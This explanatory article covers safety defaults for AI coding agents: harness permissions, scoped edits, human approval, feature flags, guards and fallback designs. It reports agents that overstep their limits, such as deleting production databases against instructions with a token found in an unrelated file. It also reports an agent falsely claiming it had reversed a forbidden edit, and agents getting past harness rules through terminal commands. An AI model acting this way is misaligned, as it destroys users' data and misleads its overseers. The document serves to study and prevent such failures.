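# Safety defaults for AI-generated software changes: fallbacks, scoped edits and human approval

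## What counts as a safety default for a software change made by AI?

A coding agent is a language model that carries out a task described in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug, by reading a program's code, editing its files, running commands and testing the result. Older coding assistants only suggested text, which did nothing until a person accepted it. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) see this shift from suggesting to executing as the main source of risk, because a model's mistake can now change code, settings or infrastructure before a person steps in. They use "operational safety" to mean avoiding unintended harm in ordinary, well-meant use, with no attacker involved.

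A safety default is a protective setting that holds unless someone deliberately changes it. Three defaults apply to changes to existing programs: the old behaviour stays available as a fallback, the AI agent edits only what the task requires, and a person approves the change before it takes effect. Each acts at a different point between a developer's request and the program customers use.

### The agent and its harness

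A language model produces only text. Separate software, which programmers call the harness, opens the files and runs the commands. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven harnesses, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. When the model's output contains a request to edit a file, the harness makes the edit and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce its next request. *How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes this cycle as gathering context, acting and checking. For example, an agent told to fix failing tests might run them, read the errors, search for the files involved, edit those files and run the tests again.

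A team can enforce rules in the harness because all of the model's requests pass through it. The harness can carry out a request, refuse it, or hold it until a person decides. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a developer can set a type of command to "allow", "prompt" or "forbidden". A command may still do more than expected once it starts, so many harnesses add a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections the command can use. Codex turns network access off by default, and its sandbox typically confines the agent to the project it is working on.

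Harnesses vary widely in their built-in safety controls. The smallest that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code, and its only built-in permission controls are caps on cost and the number of steps. Codex combines written rules, a second model that reviews risky requests, and a sandbox on three operating systems. Five of the eleven harnesses have no sandbox, and Claude Code has one that the developer must switch on. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, says that many developers let their agents proceed without asking, so the agents work with all of the developer's permissions and very little oversight.

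Teams also write rules for the model itself, such as "do not touch the payment code", in a file of standing instructions that most agents read at the start of a session. These instructions only make a good result more likely. *Balancing speed and safety*, a set of recommended controls from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, makes this point and pairs written instructions with automatic checks that block a bad change. By the definition above, an instruction on its own barely qualifies as a safety default, because it can stop working without anyone deciding that it should. A harness rule that blocks writes to the payment folder applies whatever text the model produces.

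### From request to release

For example, a developer might ask an agent to speed up the price calculation in an online shop's slow checkout. The existing code looks up the currency of each item in an order and converts each price separately. The agent assumes that all items in an order are priced in the same currency, so it rewrites the code to look up the currency once per order. But 2% of orders combine items priced in different currencies, and for those the new code produces a wrong total without an error message.

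The agent normally edits a branch, a separate copy of the code, so the shared version doesn't change. It then runs the shop's tests, small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the output with the right answer. All of them pass because none includes an order with two currencies.

Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to add the branch to the shared code, with every changed line marked. This usually starts a pipeline, a series of automatic steps that build the program, repeat the tests and scan for problems such as passwords left in the code. GitHub, the site where many teams keep their code, treats its own agent, Copilot, like an outside contributor. By default, the pipeline does not run on Copilot's changes until someone presses a button, because the steps may have access to secret keys. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*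 (2026) introduced a setting that lets administrators skip this approval.

The finished change then goes to code review, where a person examines it. If the reviewer accepts it, the team merges the branch, and the new price calculation becomes part of the code that every other developer builds on. The pipeline then deploys the new version by installing it on the machines that run the shop. AWS recommends requiring human approval twice, once after the security scans and again just before deployment to the live system.

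A team can install new code without exposing customers to it. A feature flag is a switch that selects new or old behaviour without redeploying the program, so the shop can install the faster calculation and leave it switched off. When the team turns it on, it can use a staged release, which exposes the change to a small share of users first and then to more if measurements stay healthy. Whether the change looks healthy depends on what the team measures. In this case, checkout speed would look excellent even if the calculation gave wrong results.

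Engineers use the term blast radius for how many users, files or systems a faulty change can affect. It tends to grow as the change moves toward release. On the branch, the currency mistake affects only the developer who asked for the change. After the merge it affects colleagues, and after a full release it affects every customer with a mixed order.

An agent can also make changes without a branch, pull request or reviewer. Claude Code can run any command that the developer could run from the same terminal, which may include one that alters a live database. Any protection against such a command has to come from the harness or from limits on the agent's credentials.

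### What happens when nobody decides

A default is the behavior that applies when nobody has chosen another. For example, when a Claude Code session starts in a terminal, the software looks for a permission mode, the setting that determines which actions need a person's consent. It first checks whether the developer chose a mode in the command that started the session, then whether a settings file names one. If it finds neither, it uses the built-in mode.

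For a long time, Claude Code by default asked a person before making most edits and running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a change to that default for several subscription plans on 14 August 2026. In auto mode, a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classes as risky. Enterprise customers at first had to opt in, but Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Developers who had fixed their own setting kept it, while everyone else got a different kind of protection without doing anything. The choice of default matters because it applies to people who never chose a setting. Auto mode also has a default for failed reviews, which is to deny an action if the automatic review returns no verdict on it.

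An opt-in is a developer's explicit decision to allow something that is otherwise not allowed. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes one. Copilot can write and review code, but by default it does not approve pull requests. If a team turns approvals on, Copilot's approval counts towards the number the team requires before a merge. Only a person's decision counts as an opt-in, so OWASP warns against letting an agent change its own rules files without a developer's approval.

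The idea behind safety defaults is older than coding agents. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting information in shared computers. One of them is fail-safe defaults, which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that no one has access unless they meet specified conditions.

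Their argument is about mistakes in the rules, which any large system will have. Suppose the shop gives its agent a list of folders it may edit. A month later a colleague adds a folder of refund code and forgets to update the list. The agent cannot edit the refund code, somebody who needs that edit complains, and the team corrects the list the same day. If the shop had instead listed the folders the agent may not edit, the same lapse would have left the refund code open to edits. Nobody would have complained, because nothing would have stopped working, so the team might not notice the mistake.

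Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about people who try to read or alter information without authority. They thought mechanisms that only prevent accidents, and that a user can deliberately bypass, were often essential but should not be relied on against a systematic attack. Most safety defaults for coding agents are of this kind, since the developer can usually switch them off. That is a weakness against an attacker, but much less of one against an honest mistake about currencies, because nobody is trying to get the mistake past the safeguard.

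A deeper difficulty, which Massacci, a security researcher at the University of Trento, points out, is that the principle assumes denied access is a safe state. This is usually true for a document on a shared computer. But denying a software change leaves the old program running, which is safe only to the extent that the old program is. The shop loses little if its checkout stays slow for another week, but it could lose a great deal if the blocked change would have fixed a security hole.

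### Where the three defaults act

The scoped edit applies earliest, while the agent is writing. It confines the change to the files, functions and behaviour that the task requires. In a typical violation described by AWS, an agent asked to fix a bug also rewrites the surrounding code, turns off an unreliable test or reorganises unrelated parts of the file. A harness can block edits outside certain folders, and a reviewer can send back a change that has spread. A stricter version keeps the agent out of critical code paths, meaning code whose failure would cause serious or irreversible harm, until a developer opts in. In the shop example, the currency mistake is inside the function that the developer asked the agent to change, so a perfectly scoped edit would still contain it. If the shop had classed its price calculation as critical, a developer would at least have had to decide whether an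 agent should work there.

Human approval happens at two points. In action approval, a person decides whether the agent may take a single step, such as running a command, while it is working. Code review happens once the change is complete, and people do not take the same care with both. On GitHub, a developer who requests a change from Copilot cannot also give the required approval for it, so another reviewer must. In the shop, approval helps only if the person who looks at the new calculation knows, or thinks to ask, whether an order can contain two currencies.

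The fallback applies last, at release and afterwards. If the old price calculation is still in the program behind a feature flag, the shop can return to it as soon as someone notices the wrong totals. A guard (a check made while the program runs) could send each mixed order to the old code automatically, but someone would first have to realise that mixed orders need it.

Human approval can prevent an error from taking effect. Scoped edits and staged releases mostly limit how far an error reaches. A fallback lets the team undo the change, and it is the only one of the three defaults that helps when nobody foresaw the problem or spotted it in time.

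However, undoing a change may not reverse all its effects. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a developer can reverse the edit with a couple of keystrokes. According to Anthropic's guide, the agent's actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems have no such copy, so permission settings are used to prevent unwanted actions there. In the shop's case, switching the flag off restores the old calculation within moments, but customers who paid a wrong total have still paid it, and somebody has to find and correct those orders one by one.

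## What goes wrong when a coding agent acts on a wrong assumption?

A request to a coding agent leaves most things unsaid. The developer who wanted a faster checkout didn't mention currencies, because nobody lists everything a program has to keep doing. The agent fills in the rest from the files it reads and from patterns in its training data. It can be wrong about what the user wants, what the code relies on, which environment it is working in, or what a command will do. Some incidents involve two of these mistakes, but it helps to separate them because a different check would have caught each.

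### Four kinds of wrong assumption

Code based on a wrong assumption about what the user wants can pass every test. Al Hasan and Biswas found a public bug report in which a developer had asked Claude Code to set up a database and related services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The dataset was 35 megabytes, small enough for almost any database, but the agent chose an enterprise-grade one at $375 a month without checking the dataset's size or the prices. The software worked throughout, and the developer only discovered the mistake six months later, from a bill of $2,400 for a setup that should have cost about $30.

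The currency mistake in the shop involves a wrong assumption about what the code relies on. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a real case of the same kind in a live program on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's machines. The developer told the agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent added a library for Amazon's file storage without checking whether it was compatible with Cloudflare's system. The library needed a component that the system did not provide, so the program crashed and the developer had to quickly restore an earlier version.

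The same agent also edited an existing configuration file, which the developer had forbidden, and the edit stopped the system from starting. When the developer objected, the agent said it had reversed the edit, but the changes were still there. A harness that blocked writes to existing files would have prevented the edit, but it might not have prevented the crash, because the incompatible library was added as new code, which the developer had allowed.

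Most teams run several copies of a program, so an agent can make a wrong assumption about which one it is changing. Developers try changes in a test copy, often called staging, while customers use the production copy. On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, but that volume held the production data. To delete it, the agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single deletion request to Railway, which hosted the database.

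When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation fits what happened, but an explanation a model generates afterward is weak evidence of what led to the command. The agent had standing instructions never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

Crane's and Railway's accounts of the token mostly agree, but they conflict on whether PocketOS could have had a safer one. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and writes that nothing warned PocketOS that it could also delete volumes. Crane also says that Railway offered no way to limit a token to one environment or type of operation. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token had access to the whole account, the widest of several levels,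 and that a narrower one limited to a single project or environment was available. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious.

Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so they seemed to have gone too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the next day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars. Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware both report that Railway later recovered the database. People normally deleted volumes through Railway's website, which already kept them for 48 hours as a fallback in case the owner changed their mind. Railway's API, the interface that other programs use, deleted them at once. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions now have the same 48-hour delay.

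An agent can also be wrong about what a command will do. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian trade press article, describes a July 2026 case that a developer posted on Reddit. The developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's production database and let it run commands unsupervised. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, to compare two versions of the database's structure. For this comparison, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds from the project's saved history of changes. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address as the shadow database.

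Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the saved history was out of date and didn't include them. The developer could recover most of the information from backups and other sources. Antipov's explanation is that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. The incident looks at least as much like a misunderstanding of the command, since a person might also expect a comparison to leave the data unchanged.

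### What the incident reports contain

Two research groups have collected enough of these cases to look for patterns. Al Hasan and Biswas began with 16,586 issues, which are public problem reports filed by users on GitHub, from the repositories of 13 models and coding tools. They used three language models to narrow these to 789 candidates. Three people then read the candidates, discarded setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs, and confirmed 547 safety failures. They rated 326 of the failures, about 60%, as high or critical in severity, meaning that the harm was irreversible or took extensive manual work to repair.

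More than 65% of the failures happened while the agent was fixing bugs or doing setup and configuration. This may be because people give agents those jobs most often. But those jobs also involve changing a system that already works and that other things often depend on.

In 221 of the 547 failures, the agent broke an explicit instruction. That limits what users can achieve by writing clearer requests, because these users had already stated what they wanted. In 134 cases, the agent permanently deleted data, code or system files without permission. A report could be counted in both groups.

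*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower study, covering only damage to files and data leaks from them. The researchers analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them GitHub issues. They labelled 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290, then reviewed the agent's labels. They looked for causes in the model, the harness and the user, and a report could have more than one.

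The model contributed to the incidents in 168 reports. In 76 of them it pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50 it understood the task but went too far, for instance by deleting all the project's code instead of only the files it had created. Another 27 involved incorrect use of a tool. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, which is what an unescaped tilde stands for in a terminal command. In 28 reports, the harness had dropped the user's instruction from the text available to the model when shortening a long session, a problem that a better model would not solve by itself.

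The harness contributed to the problem in 218 reports. Its rules often covered only its own file-editing tools, so an agent that could not read or delete a file with those tools did so with an ordinary terminal command. Zhong and colleagues found this loophole in 77 reports. In 52 reports, which may overlap with those 77, a filter checked a command's wording but not its effect. For example, a filter that blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting files, does not stop a short Python program that deletes the same files. Sandboxes caused trouble in 41 reports, sometimes because they blocked legitimate work and the user turned them off.

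User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the user saw a request that gave too little information to judge, such as a command to run a setup script with no indication of what the script would do. Zhong and colleagues argue that users need to see the effects of commands, and built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

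The higher count for harnesses than for models does not establish that harnesses are more often to blame. Of the 290 reports, 83 describe a weakness that had not yet harmed anyone, and a gap in a harness is easier to report before it does damage than a model's mistake is. The selection in the larger study has the opposite bias, toward model mistakes, because Al Hasan and Biswas left out six agent frameworks on the grounds that the frameworks' issue pages mostly contained problems with the tools.

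Zhong and colleagues examined the consequences in the 207 reports of confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. About 42% involved harm outside the project folder, including to system files, personal files and passwords or keys. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Another 31% were easy to reverse, and 29% took substantial effort to reverse. These figures include both mistakes and attacks, and a leaked password counts as unrecoverable even if every file is intact.

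In the reports that recorded when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed it immediately. That figure is probably too high, since people can't report damage they haven't noticed. Even so, it suggests that noticing quickly is often not enough. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

These percentages can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many sessions produced the 547 failures or the 290 reports. People also choose which incidents to report, and they are much more likely to report a lost database than an afternoon of uneventful edits. If 60% of reported failures are serious, the share of all failures that are serious could be far lower. Some reports are also wrong. Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that in October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 denied a story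 that an AI agent had deleted the edited footage of a television series.

### Asking or guessing

Experiments can measure how often agents fail, though on artificial tasks. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real problems from public Python projects, each with tests that a correct solution must pass. A language model removed detail from the problem descriptions. The study then compared three conditions: the agent received the full description, only the shortened one, or the shortened one with a requirement to question a simulated user who had the full version.

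Asking questions instead of guessing helped all six models, raising the share of problems they solved by up to 74%. With answers to its questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it achieved with the full description, while Llama 3.1, a weaker model, reached 54%. Asking added little work. Claude Sonnet 4 took 75 steps on average, up from 65, and another model took no more steps than before.

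Guessing may look more effective in this experiment than it would be at work. Some models solved problems without the missing details, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that one of them, Qwen 3 Coder, drew on knowledge from its training. The experiment used well-known public projects, and a model would not have that kind of knowledge about a company's private code.

The models rarely asked clarifying questions unless the researchers told them to. Even when encouraged to ask, most had trouble distinguishing a complete request from an incomplete one. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this well, with 89% and 84% accuracy.

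*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) measured how often and when three later models asked questions if asking was optional. Each model ran 100 sessions of office and technical tasks at a simulated company, with information missing from the instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Newer models have since replaced all three, and their rates may differ. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. By then an agent may already have edited files or run commands based on a guess.

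An agent may also ask a question and carry on without an answer. *AM-Bench* (2026), another test with incomplete tasks, still counts such a run as asking for clarification. That is reasonable for measuring whether agents notice that information is missing, but a question protects the user only if the agent waits for the reply before doing anything that depends on it.

Asking more questions is not always better. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analyses 700 incomplete programming tasks, warns that extra questions can take up the user's time without improving the result. The answers may also fill the model's input with material it can't use. *CONTRA* (2026) notes that agents sometimes ask about things that are irrelevant to the task or that the user has already explained.

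A model can find useful questions to ask by writing several versions of the program and comparing what they do. If two versions behave differently on the same input, the request probably didn't specify that behaviour. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, worked this way but asked many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA* adds a filter that keeps only questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour. In tests with four agents, it identified the necessary questions more accurately than the other methods tested, including Claude Code's normal behaviour.

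Asking the user works best for assumptions about what they want, because they know the answer. The shop's problem is harder because nothing was missing from the request to speed up the calculation. The agent would have had to suspect that mixed orders existed before it could ask about them. Comparing several versions of its code would reveal no disagreement if they all assumed one currency. The developer might not know about mixed orders either, in which case searching the order database would be more useful than asking.

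The same is true of environments and commands. The PocketOS agent could have looked up which environment the volume belonged to, and the agent using Prisma could have read what the tool does to a shadow database. A person who answers such a question from memory may make the same mistake as the agent.

### How much harm a wrong assumption does

Since some wrong assumptions will get past both questions and checks, it helps to separate what determines the damage. For a faulty change that handles many cases, a rough estimate is:

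harm = p × n × t × d

Here p is the share of cases in which the assumption is false, n is the number of cases that reach the new code each hour, t is the number of hours until someone notices the problem and stops it, and d is the damage that remains per wrong case after any repair.

In the shop, 2% of orders mix currencies. Suppose the shop takes 1,000 orders an hour, a check of the accounts reveals the problem after ten hours, and each wrong total has a lasting cost of $5 in staff time and lost goodwill. The change then produces 200 wrong totals and $1,000 of harm. Each safety default mainly affects one or two of these factors.

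| Factor | In the shop | Default that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| How often the assumption is false | 2% of orders | Human approval, if the person spots the assumption and has it corrected |
| How many cases are exposed | 1,000 orders an hour | Scoped edits, which leave other code alone, and staged release |
| How long detection takes | 10 hours | Staged release, if the team measures the right thing |
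| Whether the effect can be undone | $5 of lasting cost per wrong order | A fallback, such as the old code or a backup, with a way to repair past cases |

Because the factors multiply, a large reduction in any one of them helps. If the shop first sends only 5% of orders to the new code, the same accounts check finds 10 wrong totals instead of 200.

But the factors can also affect each other. Suppose the shop has no accounts check and learns of the problem only when a customer complains, which one in 20 affected customers does. After a full release, 20 orders an hour are wrong, so the first complaint comes after about an hour. With 5% of orders exposed, only one order an hour is wrong, and the first complaint comes after about 20 hours. Either way, about 20 customers pay a wrong total before the shop finds out. A staged release reduces the harm here only if the shop can find the mistake in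 a way that doesn't depend on how many customers it affects.

A single destructive command leaves even less time to notice a mistake. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The account rests on that post, which is no longer online. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent, while rebuilding a test environment, treated links to other folders as ordinary folders and so deleted the live files they pointed to. At about 470 files a second, a developer who stopped the command after 30 seconds would still have lost about 14,000 files. The deletion also damaged the project's stored history beyond recovery, which developers would normally use to restore old versions. A limit on the folders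 the command could reach, approval by a person who understood the links, or a copy of the files elsewhere could have helped.

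## How does keeping the existing behaviour as a fallback limit the damage?

The shop's old price calculation is slow, but it handles mixed orders correctly, even if nobody at the shop remembers that mixed orders exist. Code that has run for years often handles cases that no document records, and an agent can remove that handling without noticing. Leaving the old code in the program alongside the new code preserves it. Samani and Atkeson (2026) point out in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* that a system can rely less on a language model only if it has another component to rely on. When an agent changes an existing program, the old version is usually the easiest such component to provide.

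### Feature flags

A feature flag is an "if" statement that reads a setting and calls either the old calculation or the new one. The flag for an agent's change should be off by default, and the program should also use the old calculation if it cannot read the setting, for instance because the service that stores it is down.

Google had a worldwide outage in June 2025 after adding code without a feature flag to Service Control, the part of its cloud that checks customers' use against policies and quotas. According to Google's account, quoted in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the company released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change. Nobody made such a change during the release, so the rollout never tested the faulty part. According to the account quoted in Willison (2025), a policy change with blank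 fields reached every region within seconds on 12 June. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

Google turns flags on region by region, so a flag would have confined the crash to the regions where the flag was already on. Google also concluded that a flag would have let it catch the problem in staging, but that is hard to confirm, because someone would still have had to test a policy with blank fields there.

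Turning a flag off can also cause an outage if the rest of the system can no longer work without the new behaviour. Google Cloud (2025) reports that on 19 May 2025 a configuration change mistakenly disabled a flag in its computing service, and customers had problems for 8 hours and 42 minutes.

### Running both versions side by side

Before turning the flag on, the shop can run both calculations on every order, charge the customer the old total, and record each order where the totals differ. On a busy day with 10,000 orders an hour, 2% of them mixed, the shop would record 200 differences an hour, or about one every 18 seconds. A developer who didn't know about mixed orders would learn about them from the first few records, before any customer paid a wrong total.

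The comparison finds only the cases that occur while it runs. If a share p of orders breaks the assumption, the chance that n orders include at least one that does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2%, 228 orders give a 99% chance, and the shop receives that many in under 90 seconds. If only one order in 100,000 broke the assumption, a 99% chance would require about 460,000 orders, or 46 hours. A comparison run in March would miss any kind of order that customers place only in December.

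Running both versions takes extra computing power, and the new version must not act on anything outside the program. If both versions charged the customer's card, the customer would pay twice. The method therefore suits calculations and searches better than deletions or payments. It also treats the old answer as the right one. If the agent's task was to fix a bug, many differences will be deliberate, and somebody has to tell them from the accidental ones.

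### Staged release and automatic rollback

Suppose the shop skips the comparison and turns the new calculation on for everyone. Each hour 200 customers pay a wrong total, so if the shop takes three hours to notice, 600 customers are affected. If it instead starts by sending only 5% of orders to the new code, 500 orders an hour reach it and 10 of them come out wrong, for a total of 30 in three hours.

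Automatic rollback shortens the three hours. A monitoring program tracks measurements such as the error rate and turns the flag off when one crosses a limit. If it reacted within ten minutes, one or two customers in the 5% group would pay the wrong total.

Rollback of this kind works well for crashes and slow pages. A wrong total raises no error, so the shop would need a measurement that changes when totals are wrong. Refund requests could change too little to reveal the mistake. Suppose 3% of customers normally request a refund, which is 15 an hour in the 5% group, and one in 20 customers with a wrong total requests one because of it. The mistake then adds one request every two hours, while chance alone moves the hourly count up or down by about four, so the monitor would not detect it. Checking a few totals against the old calculation would find the mistake much sooner.

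### Guards

A guard makes the choice separately for each order. It tests the new code's assumption and sends the order to the old code if the assumption does not hold:

```
function order_total(order):
    if fast_total_flag is not on:
        return old_total(order)
    if every item in order has the same currency:
        return fast_total(order)
    record "mixed currencies" with the order number
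    return old_total(order)
```

With this guard, 9,800 orders an hour get the fast calculation and the 200 mixed orders take the old path. Customers with mixed orders wait a little longer but pay the right amount. The logging line lets the team see how often the fallback runs. Without it, a growing problem could go unnoticed.

| How the shop uses the new calculation | Orders an hour priced by it | Wrong totals an hour | Wrong totals in three hours |
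|---|---|---|---|
| For everyone | 10,000 | 200 | 600 |
| For 5% of orders | 500 | 10 | 30 |
| For everyone, with the currency guard | 9,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Side by side, charging the old total | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guard has to take less time than the faster calculation saves. If the old calculation was slow because it looked up each item's currency, a guard that repeated those lookups would cancel the improvement. The shop's software could instead set a flag on the basket whenever a customer adds an item in a second currency, so that the guard only has to check the flag.

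Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, have used guards like this for decades. A just-in-time compiler translates code while the program is running, so it can observe what data the program handles and assume the pattern will continue. *Correctness of Speculative Optimizations with Dynamic Deoptimization* (Flückiger, Scherer and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a short JavaScript loop that moves the entries of a list. One pass through the loop takes 210 instructions because a JavaScript list can hold anything, but only 13 if the compiler assumes the list holds only integers.

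The compiler keeps a way back to the general code in case the assumption fails, and returning to that code is called deoptimization. For example, V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, can compile an addition on the assumption that it will only add small integers. *Understanding and Finding JIT Compiler Performance Bugs* (2026) describes how a guard checks this and triggers deoptimization if anything else arrives. The technique began as a debugging aid. Hölzle, Chambers and Ungar (1992), in *Debugging Optimized Code with Dynamic Deoptimization*, used it in the Self programming language so that programmers could step through the code they had written, even though the compiler had rearranged it.

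Some compilers avoid testing the assumption each time the fast code runs. Most Java systems, for example, assume that no other code has replaced a given method. Flückiger and colleagues explain that these systems watch for newly loaded code, the only thing that could make the assumption false, and discard the fast version if it does. The note in the shop's basket works the same way.

A compiler may also have to switch in the middle of a calculation, when the fast code has already skipped steps that the general code relies on. It therefore stores instructions for rebuilding the missing values. Flückiger and colleagues set two conditions for this to be correct. All versions must behave the same way, and switching to the general version must give the right result even when the assumption still holds. They illustrate the second condition with a function that prints the value it receives. Its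 fast version works, but its fallback instructions would replace the value with 42, and nobody would notice until the fallback ran. A team can look for mistakes like this by turning its flag off when nothing is wrong.

Falling back reduces speed. Vitek (2022) notes in *Deoptless* that a program suddenly slows down after deoptimization, and proposes keeping several fast versions, each with different assumptions, so that the program can switch between them. The shop can easily run 200 slow calculations an hour. If a foreign sales campaign raised the share of mixed orders to 40%, it would have to run 4,000 an hour, and by then it might have given up the machines that used to do that work.

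### When nobody knew to write the guard

A compiler can generate a guard for each of its assumptions because it makes each one deliberately and keeps a record of it. The agent may not have recorded its assumption about currencies anywhere, and if neither it nor the developer thought of mixed orders, nobody will write a guard for them. The agent might add guards for problems it thought of, such as an empty order or a missing price, but every mixed order would pass them. The shop would again produce 200 wrong totals an hour, or 10 at 5% exposure, until someone noticed and turned off the flag.

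The alternative is to test the result, which can work even when nobody foresaw the cause of the error. Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, proposed a way to do this in his 1975 paper *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (reprinted as Randell, 1978). The paper addresses mistakes that remain in a program's design as well as hardware failures.

Melliar-Smith's NASA report *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (1983) describes Randell's method, the recovery block, in detail. The program runs its preferred version of a calculation and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails the test, or the version crashes or takes too long, the program restores every value the version changed and runs an alternative. If all the alternatives fail, the block reports an error to the surrounding program. The programmer does not have to work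 out what went wrong, because the restoration removes the failed version's effects on the program's own data.

Melliar-Smith notes that earlier releases of a program provide many alternatives, and relays a suggestion from NASA staff that closely resembles the fallback for AI-written changes. An aircraft maker would first build a simple flight control program and check it at great expense. Airlines would later want a smoother ride and better fuel economy, and each modification could introduce faults. The maker could run the modified version first and always keep the original program and its acceptance test as a fallback.

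How much the fallback helps then depends on the test. Let f be the chance that the preferred version gives a wrong result, and g the chance that the test misses it. If both are small and the faults are independent, Melliar-Smith's analysis implies that a single recovery block lets through a wrong result with a probability of about f × g. In the shop, f is 2%, so a test that missed one wrong total in ten would let through 20 wrong totals an hour instead of 200. Adding a second or third alternative makes almost no difference, because an error that the test misses never triggers any of them.

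The weak point of this estimate is its assumption of independence. If F is the chance of an error from a misunderstanding shared by the new version, the test and the old version, the total chance of error becomes about f × g + F, and a better test does not reduce F. Melliar-Smith concluded that recovery blocks could not by themselves make flight control software reliable enough, but could let engineers modify an already reliable program without making it worse.

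Good tests can also be hard to write. Melliar-Smith gives the example of a program that sorts a list of numbers and a test that checks whether the result is in order and has the same sum as the original. The program could turn 4, 1 into 2, 3 and still pass. Testing the shop's totals is similarly difficult, because the only exact test is to run the old calculation. A simpler test that rejects implausible totals would catch 5,000 yen counted as 5,000 euros, but would probably miss 50 dollars counted as 50 euros.

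Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a related design called Simplex in 2001. It pairs a complex program that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation on the design, writes that it keeps the safety of the simple program while gaining the features of the complex one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, also uses sorting as an example, and closes the gap left by the sum test. The fast, unverified program can only rearrange the items, not alter, add or delete them, so a quick check that the list is in order shows that the answer is right. If the fast program fails the check or runs out of time, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list.

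Physical machines need a different test, because often nobody can say whether a steering command is correct. Simplex accepts a command if the simple controller could still recover from the resulting situation. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is new and sophisticated. Its backup uses control rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions that the backup can handle.

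For the same reason, a test just before the payment is much more useful than the same test in the nightly accounts. A fallback can replace a wrong total until the shop charges the customer's card. After that, the shop also has to issue a refund.

Simplex requires proof that the fallback is safe, and few companies have proved anything about their old code. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks made while the system runs can replace that proof. In the shop, this would mean applying the plausibility test to the old calculation's totals too.

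### What a fallback needs in order to work

The old code can serve as a fallback only if it still runs. It has to remain in the program, work with the current versions of everything around it, and have enough computing power. Code that nobody has used for months may meet none of these requirements. The conditions it was written for may also have changed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that Simplex can fail after physical damage to a machine, because its designers built the simple controller for the undamaged machine.

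Something must reliably detect the failure. A team can have a language model judge another model's work, which requires no precise test, but the judge may miss errors. Samani and Atkeson recount an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks and accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Newer models are much more capable, but the experiment shows why a team should measure a judge's errors before relying on it. For errors that are serious even when rare, Samani and Atkeson recommend a safeguard that someone has verified independently of the model.

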